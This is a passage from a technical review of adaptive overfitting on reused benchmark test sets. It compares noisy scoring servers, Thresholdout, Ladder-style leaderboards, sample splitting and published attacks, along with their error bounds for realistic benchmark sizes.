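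A median of block averages can also serve as an ordinary score. The table compares how many items are required for 100 submissions with τ = 0.05 and the same chance of failure. Every figure omits constant factors, so only large differences mean much.

| Server | Items needed, in multiples of 1/τ² | Error limit near 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise (Dagan and Kur) | 24 | no smaller |
| Votes from random items (Blanc) | 48 | shrinks, but not below τ² |
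| Private median of block averages (Feldman and Steinke) | 184 | can shrink below τ² |
| Random subsample plus Laplace noise (Fish and colleagues) | 675 | no smaller |

### Random subsets that save money

Running a large model on every item is expensive, so an evaluator may already be using random subsets for reasons unrelated to overfitting. With Blanc's server, the 400 draws cover about 330 different items on average, so the model doesn't have to answer the other 670.

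An evaluator would more naturally pick 400 different items for each submission. The theorem then treats the score as one answer with w = 400 and r = 401, and the bound on information rises from 1.6 nats to 640, which is no help. Against the guessers, however, this server does nearly as well as the voting server. The outcome is much worse if the evaluator picks 400 items once and uses them for everybody:

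| How the server uses the 1,000 items | Expected score of the guessers' majority | Random error of an honest model near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All items, exact score | 60% | 1.6 points |
| 400 votes, new draws for each submission | 55% | 3.0 points |
| 400 different items, new subset for each submission | 56% | 2.5 points |
| 400 different items, one subset for everybody | 66% | 2.5 points |

The last two servers take the same compute to run and are equally accurate for an honest model, but the attacker gains 16 points on one and 6 on the other. A fixed subset is just a smaller benchmark with exact scores. Its 400 items are drawn at random once, before the first submission, and every score is computed on those same items. Choosing the items cleverly instead of at random doesn't help if everyone is still scored on the same ones.

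A fixed subset does make close comparisons easier, because both models are scored on the same items. In the earlier example, A solves 60 items that B misses and B solves 50 that A misses, and both models score near 80%. If each model gets its own 400 draws, the difference between their scores has a random error of 2.8 points. If they share the draws, the error is 1.7 points. The evaluator can get the same advantage without a fixed subset by drawing new items for each comparison and recording "A better", "B better" or "no difference" for each item. Such a vote has three possible values, so by Blanc's formula it reveals at most twice as much as an ordinary vote, which is no more than two separate scores would reveal.

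The evaluator should publish only the total, however the items are drawn. A list showing which of 400 items the model solved has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, so publishing one would make the information bound meaningless. Resubmissions must also count, because a developer who submits the same model 25 times and averages the results cuts the voting noise from 2.5 points to 0.5.

The amount of randomness matters even in principle. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any server without randomness, some developer can force an error of more than ten points within about n submissions, up to a logarithmic factor. The developer lists every test set consistent with the scores so far, works out what the server would answer on each, and submits a model for which those answers differ. Each answer eliminates a constant fraction of the list.

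If the server has a limited number of random bits, the limit on submissions rises from n to n plus that number. Picking 400 items out of 1,000 once takes fewer than 1,000 bits, so a fixed subset can't approach the n² submissions that fresh randomness allows. Computing a single score from 400 fresh draws takes about 4,000 bits.

The attack requires unlimited computing power because the list of possible test sets is enormous. Against developers with ordinary computers, Cohen and colleagues show that a server can expand a few random bits with a pseudorandom generator and still handle about n² submissions. An evaluator can therefore draw the items with ordinary software, as long as the seed is secret and the generator is cryptographically strong. But a script that resets to the same seed before every run will draw the same 400 items each time.

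## Does publishing only improvements make a test set last longer?

All the servers described so far return a score for every submission, and in the worst case the number of test items they need grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Most of those scores matter little to anyone but the developer. If 1,000 models are submitted and twelve beat the current leader, an organiser could publish only those twelve scores. Several methods work this way, and they can need far fewer test items, roughly in proportion to log k for k submissions, as long as there is rarely anything to publish. A leaderboard that ranks models in many different ways doesn't meet that condition.

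### Why a "no" is nearly free

The main tool is the **sparse vector technique**, a standard method from differential privacy. Suppose a server with 1,000 test items compares each model's score with a threshold of 80% and publishes only a yes or a no. It adds Laplace noise to the threshold once, keeps the noisy threshold secret, and adds fresh noise to each score before comparing.

Replacing one test item moves every score by at most 0.1 points. If the secret threshold were also 0.1 points higher, every score that was below it would still be below it, so all the "no" answers would stay the same. Laplace noise makes the two threshold positions almost equally likely. The same shift preserves any number of "no" answers, so their number doesn't affect the privacy loss.

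After each "yes", the server deducts a fixed amount from the privacy budget, because raising the threshold could turn that "yes" into a "no" unless the noise on that score also rises, by up to 0.2 points. The server then draws new noise for the threshold. The total number of submissions matters only because the largest of the many noise values must still be small, and that value grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

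### Checking for overfitting only

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, applies this technique to a test set that developers use to check results from their training data. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, such as four percentage points, and add secret noise to it.
2. For each submitted model, compute the average loss on the training set and on the test set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training average. The developer knew that number already, so the only news is that the test set roughly agrees with it.
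4. If they differ by more, return the test average plus noise, deduct one from a budget of B such answers, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If the noise on the returned averages has scale σ, the total privacy loss is 2B/(σn), however many models the developer checks. With 10,000 test items and a noise scale of one percentage point, each detected case of overfitting adds 0.02 to ε. The transfer theorem then implies that the answers also hold for fresh items. The number of models can be exponential in n, provided the number of overfitted ones stays somewhat below n².

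Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data whose attributes had no relation to the labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then combined up to 500 of these, with equal weights, into a classifier.

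About 5% of the attributes, or 500 out of 10,000, pass such a check by luck. On average, each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the labels it was checked on. Together, the 500 shift the classifier's total by 7.6 in the right direction. The total has a standard deviation of 22, so this shift is enough to get 63% of those labels right. In the experiment, the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary held-out set averaged just over 63% across 100 runs, although no classifier can do better than 50% on fresh data.

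With Thresholdout's threshold set to 0.04, the analyst learned very little about the held-out set. An attribute's training and held-out correlations typically differ by only 0.014, so the server nearly always returned the training value. The final classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the held-out examples, but its published accuracy could be off by up to four points, because Thresholdout does not correct differences that small. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

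These runs used much less noise than the theorem requires. With the constants in the proof, checking 1,000 models to within five points with 95% confidence takes about seven million held-out items, even if the budget covers only one overfitted model. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) measured how pessimistic such bounds are. In its simulations, Thresholdout answered 40,000 queries, about 200 of them adaptive, to within ten points whenever the dataset had more than 5,000 items. The best proven bounds gave no useful guarantee at that size.

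Guess and Check lets any server guess an answer and its margin of error, then tests the guess on separate held-out data. If the guess fails, the method returns a rounded held-out value, and later guesses have to pass a stricter check. In one run with 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 guesses failed, and the certified margins were almost always within a factor of two of the real errors.

Thresholdout is also less practical for large neural networks. A large network can memorise its training set, which brings its training loss near zero whatever its test loss is. The gap between the two losses would then exceed the threshold, so every such submission would use up some of the budget. The proof still holds if another estimate replaces the training average, so an organiser could use the average on a public set of practice items, if developers can be trusted not to train on them.

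Dwork and colleagues also describe a method without noise, called SparseValidate. It answers any yes-or-no question about the test set until it has given B "yes" answers. The proof counts the possible patterns of answers. If at most five of 1,000 answers are "yes", there are about eight trillion patterns, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if any answer could be "yes". Reusing the test set therefore multiplies the chance of a misleading result by at most eight trillion, and a few thousand items are usually enough to keep that chance small. Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate doesn't require the statistic to have low sensitivity.

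### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, in which the organiser mainly has to get the best-so-far score right. Its error is the largest gap in any round between the published loss and the lowest population loss so far. The organiser chooses a step size η, and the server follows a short rule:

1. Compute the exact test loss of the new submission.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
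3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

This proof also counts possible histories. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with steps of five points the published best can improve only about 20 times. A list of the rounds with an improvement and the new values describes everything a developer has seen. For k submissions, this list takes at most (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits, which is 358 bits for 1,000 submissions and 578 for a million. With a test set of 100,000 items, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all possible histories at once gives a 95% margin of 3.6 points for 1,000 submissions and 4.5 for a million, on top of the five-point step. With only 1,000 items, both margins would be ten times larger, which is too large to be useful.

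With the best step size, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt prove that no server can achieve an error below order √(log(k)/n), even when the models are fixed in advance.

This leaderboard publishes few scores that a majority vote of coin-flipping guessers could use. The tenth guesser has a one in ten chance of beating the first nine, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance of beating the first 99, so even without a minimum step, only about five of the 100 guessers would set a record. A majority vote of those five would score about 54%, no more than the best single guesser.

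A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It requires the new model to beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between them. In the earlier example of a one-point lead, the standard error is 1.05 points, so the leaderboard wouldn't change. They don't prove a guarantee for this version. When they replayed 1,785 submissions through it from a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle, the only changes in the top ten were a few swaps between fifth and eighth place.

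They also suggest that the Ladder may explain why reusing a test set sometimes causes little trouble. Developers who look at the test score only to see whether their new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves, even if the server publishes every score.

### A noisier Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes how an attacker can get around the Ladder by making every guesser set a record. Suppose some test items are so easy that the attacker knows their answers. The attacker gets most of them wrong on purpose at first, then corrects a few more with each submission. Each new guesser beats the last one by more than a step, so the server publishes its score. The attacker then subtracts the known improvement to see how well the guesser did on the remaining items.

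With a step of η, the attacker can set about 1/η records, and a vote among that many guessers overstates its score by about √(1/(ηn)). A larger step reduces this error but makes the published scores coarser. The two errors are equal when η is about n^(−1/3), the error rate in the Ladder's guarantee. Hardt proves that no leaderboard can improve on this rate if it publishes nearly exact test losses whenever it updates.

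The Shaky Ladder therefore adds Laplace noise to the threshold, to each score before the comparison, and to each score it publishes. With the sparse vector technique, only the published scores add to the privacy loss. A server that publishes k noisy scores needs about √k/τ² items for an error of τ. The Shaky Ladder publishes only about 1/τ scores, so it needs about τ^(−5/2) items, and its error on n items falls to order n^(−2/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error on 10,000 items is 2.5 points instead of 4.6. It would be 1.0 point if the models were fixed in advance.

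No one knows yet whether a better leaderboard can close the rest of the gap. Hardt conjectures that one can, but shows that any improvement on n^(−2/5) would also improve the best known methods for answering general adaptive queries. In simulations of the ordinary majority vote, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the overfitting. That standard deviation is 3 percentage points on 10,000 items, which may be acceptable, but 9.5 points on 1,000 items is too large.

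*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Its system, REUSE, reveals to the agent only which of its proposed changes, if any, were accepted. To accept a change, REUSE requires evidence strong enough to allow for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have led to that change, so the required evidence gets stronger over time. Suppose the agent proposes eight changes per round, the old and new versions disagree on 5% of 10,000 items, and the permitted chance of any false acceptance is 5%. By the paper's formula, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect rises from 0.8 points in the first round to 2.8 points in round 200 after ten accepted changes.

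Sun and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B propose changes to a program that classifies forest land, over 200 rounds per run. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final programs came within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

All these rules must be in place before the first score is published. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) treats the Ladder, its noisy version and the reusable held-out set as complements to statistical checks made after publication.

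### When there are many ways to be best

A company that wants a coding assistant and one that wants a translator may rank the same models differently. Many benchmarks therefore report several criteria, and some let users choose their own weights. Allouah and Duchi ask what happens to the Ladder's advantage on such benchmarks.

In their model, a benchmark measures d losses for each submission, such as one for each task, which together form the submission's profile. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses a weighting of d non-negative weights that add up to 1. The server returns an estimate of the lowest weighted population loss among all models submitted so far. Developers and users may both react to earlier answers.

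More weightings mean more records. Take two criteria and three models, submitted in the order X, Y, Z:

| Model | Profile | Loss with equal weights | Loss with all weight on the second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, Y beats X by 0.1, but Z sets no record. With all the weight on the second criterion, Z beats both earlier models by at least 0.3. So each new model is the best so far under some weighting, by a margin of at least 0.1. **Frontier capacity** is the length of the longest such sequence possible for a given margin and set of permitted weightings.

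For a margin of 0.1 and a single criterion, the capacity is 11, because a loss that starts at 1 can fall by 0.1 only ten times. With ten criteria, the capacity is 101 if users may rank models by only one criterion at a time. If users may combine the criteria freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. The proof places the profiles on a curved surface where each point is best under its own weighting of the criteria, and the number of well-separated points on such a surface multiplies with each added criterion.

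An attacker can use a long sequence of this kind to turn a best-so-far leaderboard into a server that scores everything. The attacker gives each guesser one of the profiles, which the guesser's luck on the test items shifts slightly, and then requests the weighting under which that profile is best. The server must return the guesser's loss, and the attacker subtracts the known part. The leaderboard therefore answers as many adaptive queries as there are profiles in the sequence, and it needs about as many test items as any other server answering that many queries.

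For a fixed accuracy, Allouah and Duchi obtain the following requirements:

- If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items has to grow only like log k, as it does for the Ladder.
- Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k, the number of items has to grow like √k, as it does for a server that publishes every score.

Between these cases, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Squaring the number of submissions only doubles the number of criteria at which the Ladder's advantage disappears. The constant is unknown, so an organiser can't use the theorem to determine whether ten criteria are too many. In a simulation with 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria were enough to reveal how lucky each guesser had been. With the most submissions tried, the leaderboard's error was more than four times its error with a single fixed weighting.

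Publishing only the winner's name doesn't avoid the problem. The attacker can submit two models with the same profile, one shifted by a guesser's luck and the other by a known amount, and the winner's name shows which shift was better. The attacker can then narrow down the guesser's score by binary search with a few more pairs, using a new profile for each pair so that no earlier model can win. The number of pairs per guesser depends on the accuracy but not on k, so the √k requirement remains.

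### A Ladder for every weighting

To get the best possible protection, Allouah and Duchi extend the noisy Ladder to several criteria. The obvious extension, testing each new model under the weighting that the user has just requested, can discard a model that would win under a later weighting. Suppose the server has kept a model with losses (0, 1), and a model with losses (1, 0) arrives while the user is asking only about the first criterion. The server discards the new model because its loss on that criterion is higher. If the next user asks only about the second criterion, the discarded model would be the best by the widest possible margin, but the server no longer has its scores.

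The Frontier Ladder checks all the weightings at once:

1. Start with a list that contains only the worst possible profile, with a loss of 1 on every criterion.
2. For each new model, compute its exact losses on the test items and find the permitted weighting under which it improves most on the list.
3. Use the sparse vector technique to test whether that improvement exceeds a threshold.
4. If it does, add Gaussian noise to each of the model's losses and put the noisy profile on the list.
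5. Answer the user's request with the lowest weighted loss on the list.

Frontier capacity limits how often step 4 can happen. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of criteria, the method needs about as many items as the square root of the capacity, plus log k. With one criterion, it has the same n^(−2/5) error as the Shaky Ladder. Publishing the whole list increases the number of items needed by at most a constant factor.

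With several criteria, the proven bounds on the length of the list quickly become too large to help. For five criteria and an error of ten points, the general bound is about 10¹³. For any realistic number of submissions, the organiser could just as well add ordinary noise to the best weighted loss and accept the √k requirement.

Restricting the weightings is more promising. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the √k requirement applies only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Ten separate best-so-far scores would therefore keep most of the Ladder's advantage, but a user who cares about a mixture of criteria couldn't find the best model for that mixture.

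### Attacks on four language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger by applying the router attack described earlier, which combines two real models, to archived results from HELM Capabilities, LiveBench, HELM Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard. These are four collections of tasks for language models. The archives contain the two models' scores on each item, so Allouah and Duchi could evaluate thousands of routers without running any models.

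They set aside some items to choose two models that make different mistakes, then divided the rest into a reused set and a held-out set. They compared two kinds of leaderboard, both of which already withhold most scores:

- **Scalar feedback** reveals a router's average loss only if it is a new record.
- **Pareto feedback** reveals a router's loss on each task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

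The attacker submitted up to 2,048 models on LiveBench and up to 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. A false winner is a final majority-vote router that ranks first among the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference at any point between the published best average loss and the best average loss on the held-out items. The table gives the gap's 90th percentile over 250 trials, each with a new split of the items.

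| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused items | Routers with published results (Pareto / scalar) | Score gap in points (Pareto / scalar) | False winners (Pareto / scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 12,964 / 0.01 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
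| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

Much of the difference comes from how many routers had their results published. Scalar feedback gave the attacker at most about two useful results per trial, while Pareto feedback gave hundreds or thousands. On HELM Lite, the attacker combined Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked fourth and third among 14 real models. With Pareto feedback, the final router almost always ranked first on the reused items, but its average rank on the held-out items was 4.1, so it was no better than the two models it combined.

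Not all of the score gap comes from adaptive overfitting. With scalar feedback on HELM Lite, routers almost never set a record, so the attacker had practically nothing to react to, but the gap was still 2.0 points. Those 2.0 points must come from ordinary chance and selection. LiveBench had only 204 reused items, which probably explains why even two published results were often enough to produce a false winner there.

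Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, helped scalar leaderboards more than Pareto ones. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to improve by more than half a point under some weighting, the false-winner rate with Pareto feedback was still 66.8%, compared with 8.4% for scalar feedback with the same margin. Larger margins reduced both rates further, but very large ones also hid real improvements, so the published best scores became less accurate again. These leaderboards all published exact values, so the experiments don't measure how much the noise in the Frontier Ladder would help.

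Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Real developers don't submit 32,768 random routers and combine them by vote. But a developer who studies a table of task scores after every release responds to much more than a single record, so the Ladder gives no reason to expect that developer's scores to remain valid. To settle the question, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh items.

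## How many submissions can a benchmark of realistic size support?

The square-root rate describes how the required number of items grows with the number of submissions, but it leaves out the constants, which determine whether a benchmark with a few hundred items gets any useful protection. The constants are easy to work out for a server that adds Gaussian noise to every score. With them included, a benchmark of 1,000 items can support only about 40 submissions, even if a typical error of ten percentage points is acceptable. At that size, adding noise works less well than giving each submission its own 25 items.

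### Noise plus bias

Suppose the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of k scores on n items, and a developer then chooses a model based on those scores. Four steps give a bound on the expected difference between that model's test loss and its population loss.

1. As in the derivation of the square-root rate, compare how likely the k noisy scores are on the true test set and on a neighbouring one. The logarithm of the ratio is at most k/(2n²s²) on average.
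2. The test set has n independent items, so the scores reveal at most n times as much about the whole set. That is I = k/(2ns²) nats of information.
3. For a model fixed in advance, the test loss scatters around the population loss no more widely than a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A deviation of √(2I) standard deviations has a probability of roughly e^−I, and it takes about I nats to pick out an event that rare. Daniel Russo and James Zou made this idea precise: I nats can produce an expected bias of at most √(2I) standard deviations.
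4. Multiplying √(2I) by 1/(2√n) gives a limit on the bias of √k/(2ns).

The sum of noise and bias, s + √k/(2ns), is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens at s = k^(1/4)/√(2n). The total is then

typical error = √2 · k^(1/4) / √n.

With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the best noise has a standard deviation of 7.1 points and the bias is at most 7.1 points, for a total of at most 14.1 points.

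The formula assumes independent items and losses between 0 and 1. It gives the expected error of one score, such as the final submission's, and leaves out ordinary sampling error, which adds little (at most 1.6 points on 1,000 items). A guarantee that covers every score at once with high probability requires a much wider margin of error.

### Giving each submission its own items

The obvious alternative is **sample splitting**, in which the organiser divides the items into k equal shares and scores each submission on an unused share. The scores then stay valid without added noise, even if submissions are adaptive. But each score uses only n/k items, so for a model near 50% its standard error is 0.5 · √(k/n). The organiser must also know k in advance.

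The table compares the two methods for several benchmark sizes. Two of the sizes come from *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private programming tasks, and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Artificial Analysis counts both towards its overall ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, has 500 tasks. Each cell gives the typical error in percentage points, first with noise and then with splitting. A dash means there are fewer items than submissions.

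| Test items | 10 submissions | 100 submissions | 1,000 submissions | 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 (FrontierCode 2.0) | 22 / 14 | 39 / 44 | 69 / – | over 100 / – |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 11 / 7.1 | 20 / 22 | 36 / – | 63 / – |
| 1,000 (HLE-Diamond) | 8.0 / 5.0 | 14 / 16 | 25 / 50 | 45 / – |
| 2,000 | 5.6 / 3.5 | 10 / 11 | 18 / 35 | 32 / – |
| 10,000 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 4.5 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 16 | 14 / 50 |
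| 50,000 (ImageNet) | 1.1 / 0.7 | 2.0 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 7.1 | 6.3 / 22 |

A score with an error above 50 points is worthless, because a server that always published 50% would never be off by more than that. Adding noise gives a smaller error than splitting the benchmark only beyond 64 submissions, whatever the benchmark's size, since √2 · k^(1/4) equals 0.5 · √k at k = 64.

Solving the two formulas for k shows how many submissions each benchmark can support with the better method:

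| Test items | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 156 | 2,500 |
| 50,000 | about 3,900 | 62,500 |

Splitting is always the better method for the three current benchmarks. Adding noise becomes better than splitting at around 2,000 items if an error of ten points is acceptable, and at several times that many if the error must stay within five points.

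Splitting looks even better relative to Gaussian noise when scores are high. At a score of 95%, the standard error from splitting is 0.22 · √(k/n), less than half its value at 50%, while the formula for Gaussian noise stays the same. This moves the break-even point from 64 submissions to about 1,800. A server whose randomness also shrinks near 100%, like Blanc's voting server, would reduce this advantage.

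### A margin for every score at once

An organiser would rather promise that all k published scores are valid. Rogers and colleagues derived the tightest margins they could for this promise by combining the information argument above with the imaginary monitor who picks out the worst score in a competition.

With 10,000 items, 100 submissions and 95% confidence, the paper's argument gives a margin of about 25 points, compared with a typical error of 4.5. (The printed formula gives 18, but it includes only half of the noise term that the paper's tail bound implies.) Splitting gives 20 points under the same conditions. For 500 items, the margin with noise exceeds 100 points. The margin is this wide partly because the proof bounds the average squared error and then converts that bound into a probability, which makes the margin grow like one over the square root of the permitted failure rate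 instead of logarithmically.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that the proven bounds beat splitting only when both the dataset and the number of submissions are large. By the same calculation, the bounds start to beat splitting for a ten-point margin at about 85,000 items, which is enough for roughly 190 submissions. Few language model benchmarks are close to that size.

A better proof could not lower the proven limit on the typical error by much. Rogers and colleagues simulated the most damaging single adaptive query for a simple kind of random data, in which every item has k random yes-or-no features and a random label. The first k queries measure how often each feature agrees with the label. The last query combines the features into a classifier, weighting each by how strongly it appears to agree with the label. With 5,000 items and a server that adds Gaussian noise, the resulting error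 was within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit, even after 50,000 queries.

The majority vote of coin-flipping guessers gives similar results. On 1,000 items, with 100 guessers and the recommended noise of 7.1 points, the vote's score is 2.2 points above its true accuracy. If the attacker weights each guesser by how far its noisy score is from 50%, the gap rises to 2.8 points. Both gaps are below the 7.1-point limit on the bias.

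The noise can also distort scores more than the attack it is meant to prevent. On a 500-item benchmark that reports exact scores, taking the vote of 100 guessers gains 14 points. The noisy server's typical error on the same benchmark is up to 20 points, and ten of those come from noise that also affects every honest developer's score.

### The gaps between leading models

These errors are large compared with the differences that leaderboard readers care about. A table in R&D World (2026) gives scores from June 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points.

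More recent results are no easier to separate. In the model comparison on Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, about a model released in November 2026, the top two models are 2.1 points apart on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, three of the five scores lie between 61.2% and 61.8%. The gap is wider on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where the top two scores are 74.2% and 67.7%.

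Even that gap of 6.5 points would be hard to guarantee. If 1,000 items were split evenly among ten submissions, the scores of two models near 70% would each have a standard error of 4.6 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of 6.5 points. A noisy server handling 100 submissions would need 50,000 items to bring the typical error down to two points, and 800,000 to bring it down to half a point.

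An organiser can also keep k small by replacing the items. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its ranking and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered. A fresh set of items starts with an unused privacy budget. In the table, though, a set of 132 tasks has a typical error of 14 points after only ten submissions, so the organiser would have to replace the items very often for replacement alone to provide a guarantee.

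### A better rate with enormous constants

Lyu and Talwar left open whether a server that splits its data into blocks could need fewer items than Gaussian noise does. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, constructed one in November 2026. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

√k/τ + 1/τ²

items to answer k adaptive queries with error τ, where Gaussian noise needs √k/τ². This nearly matches the known lower bound, and the proof has passed a computer check in the formal language Lean.

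For τ = 0.05 and 10,000 submissions, the new expression gives 2,400 and the old one gives 40,000. Up to about 1/τ² submissions, or 400 here, the required benchmark size is of the same order as for a single submission.

The saving comes from asking less of privacy. With Gaussian noise, the total ε has to be about as small as τ, because the plain average over the test items must remain valid. Gribelyuk and colleagues instead show that with a much larger ε, some slightly uneven weighting of the items still gives valid answers to all the queries. Nobody knows that weighting in advance, so the server has to approach it step by step:

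1. Split the items into several blocks and give every item in a block the same weight.
2. For each submission, compute the weighted average loss in every block and privately compare neighbouring blocks.
3. If two neighbours disagree by more than a threshold, adjust the weights so that their averages move closer together, then start the comparisons again. The last block always keeps equal weights, so it serves as an anchor.
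4. When all neighbours agree, publish the first block's average with a little noise.

Each correction brings the weights measurably closer to a valid set, which limits the total number of corrections. Blocks nearer the anchor need fewer corrections, so they can have stronger privacy without needing more items, and the anchor's plain average stays valid.

Benchmarks cannot currently use this method. With the constants in the proof, a ten-point margin requires eleven blocks of more than ten trillion items each. These constants were not optimized, so later versions may need far less data, but the requirement would have to fall by a factor of billions to be practical.

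The method for similar models in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* has the same problem, because its error also includes powers of the logarithm of the number of possible items. For questions of 1,000 letters, that logarithm is above 3,000. This would cancel the method's gain, which is at most a factor of √k, unless k were in the millions.

### Why a wide margin doesn't show that scores are wrong

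All these margins are worst-case guarantees. Suppose two developers each submit 100 models to a benchmark of 1,000 items that reports exact scores. The first uses the guessers and the vote and gains ten points, while the second prepared all 100 models in advance and gains at most about four points from selection. On a noisy server, the formula would give both the same 14-point margin, because it depends only on the numbers of items and submissions.

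The **realised bias** is the actual gap between a model's test loss and its population loss. It depends on what the developers did with the scores, and an organiser can estimate it by running the same models on fresh items. A margin of 20 points on SWE-bench Verified therefore means that nobody can rule out a large error from the number of submissions alone, but it doesn't estimate the error. Most leaderboards publish exact scores, which the formula for noise doesn't cover, and those scores may still be accurate.

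Even deliberate attacks often produce much smaller score gaps than the worst case. The largest gap that Allouah and Duchi report, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, is about 12 points. The formula gives 53 for a noisy server with as many items and submissions. Their server differed in that it withheld many of the scores, but the attack was also more limited, because a router could change the result only on prompts where its two models had different scores.

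### Margins that depend on what developers do

Guess and Check, the method in which Rogers and colleagues test each guessed score on separate items, gives narrower margins when developers don't overfit much. It accepts a guess if the score on the checking items differs from it by no more than the promised margin minus the checking items' own margin,

√( ln(2/βᵢ) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of checking items and βᵢ is the part of the permitted failure probability that the method sets aside for submission i. This part shrinks slowly, like 1/i². After a failed guess, βᵢ must also allow for every history that could have led to this point.

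With 1,000 checking items and 95% confidence, the checking margin is 8.3 points at the 100th submission and 10.7 points at the 10,000th if no guess fails. If the 100th guess fails when the promised margin is 15 points, the checking margin for the next submission rises to 10.6 points, about the same increase as 9,900 more successes would cause.

The promised margin must be wider still, because the two sets of items give slightly different scores even for an honest model. If the guesses also come from 1,000 items, that difference has a standard deviation of 2.2 points for a model near 50%, before any noise is added. An organiser with 2,000 items in total would therefore have to promise a margin of something like 15 to 20 points, which is wide but could hold for thousands of submissions.

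Most queries in the experiments were random, but a few were designed to overfit by combining earlier answers. These were spaced further and further apart. With guesses from a Gaussian server, Guess and Check could certify about 100 times as many answers as the best proven bound for Gaussian noise. It beat the simple baselines, splitting and rounding, when the dataset had about 2,000 items or more. With 8,000 items or more, guesses from Thresholdout increased the number of certified answers by nearly another factor of 100. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% made hardly any difference.

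High scores also increase the number of answers that can be certified. When the true value of every query was 90% and the promised margin was five points, a check that accounted for the smaller variance certified up to almost 100 times as many answers as one that ignored it. Many leading models now score in that range, but most of the benchmarks they score on have fewer than the 2,000 items at which the method began to help.

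## How much has test-set reuse distorted scores in practice?

Where researchers have measured adaptive overfitting, it has usually raised scores by less than two percentage points, even on test sets reused for years. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and prediction competitions. Experiments on AI agents that try to raise a score on their own are recent and cover only hundreds of submissions.

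The basic way to measure distortion from test-set reuse is to score the same models on fresh items. But a model may also do worse on fresh items because they are harder, because its old score was lucky, or because it saw the old items in training. The studies differ mainly in how well they rule out these other explanations.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original image sources and labelling instructions.

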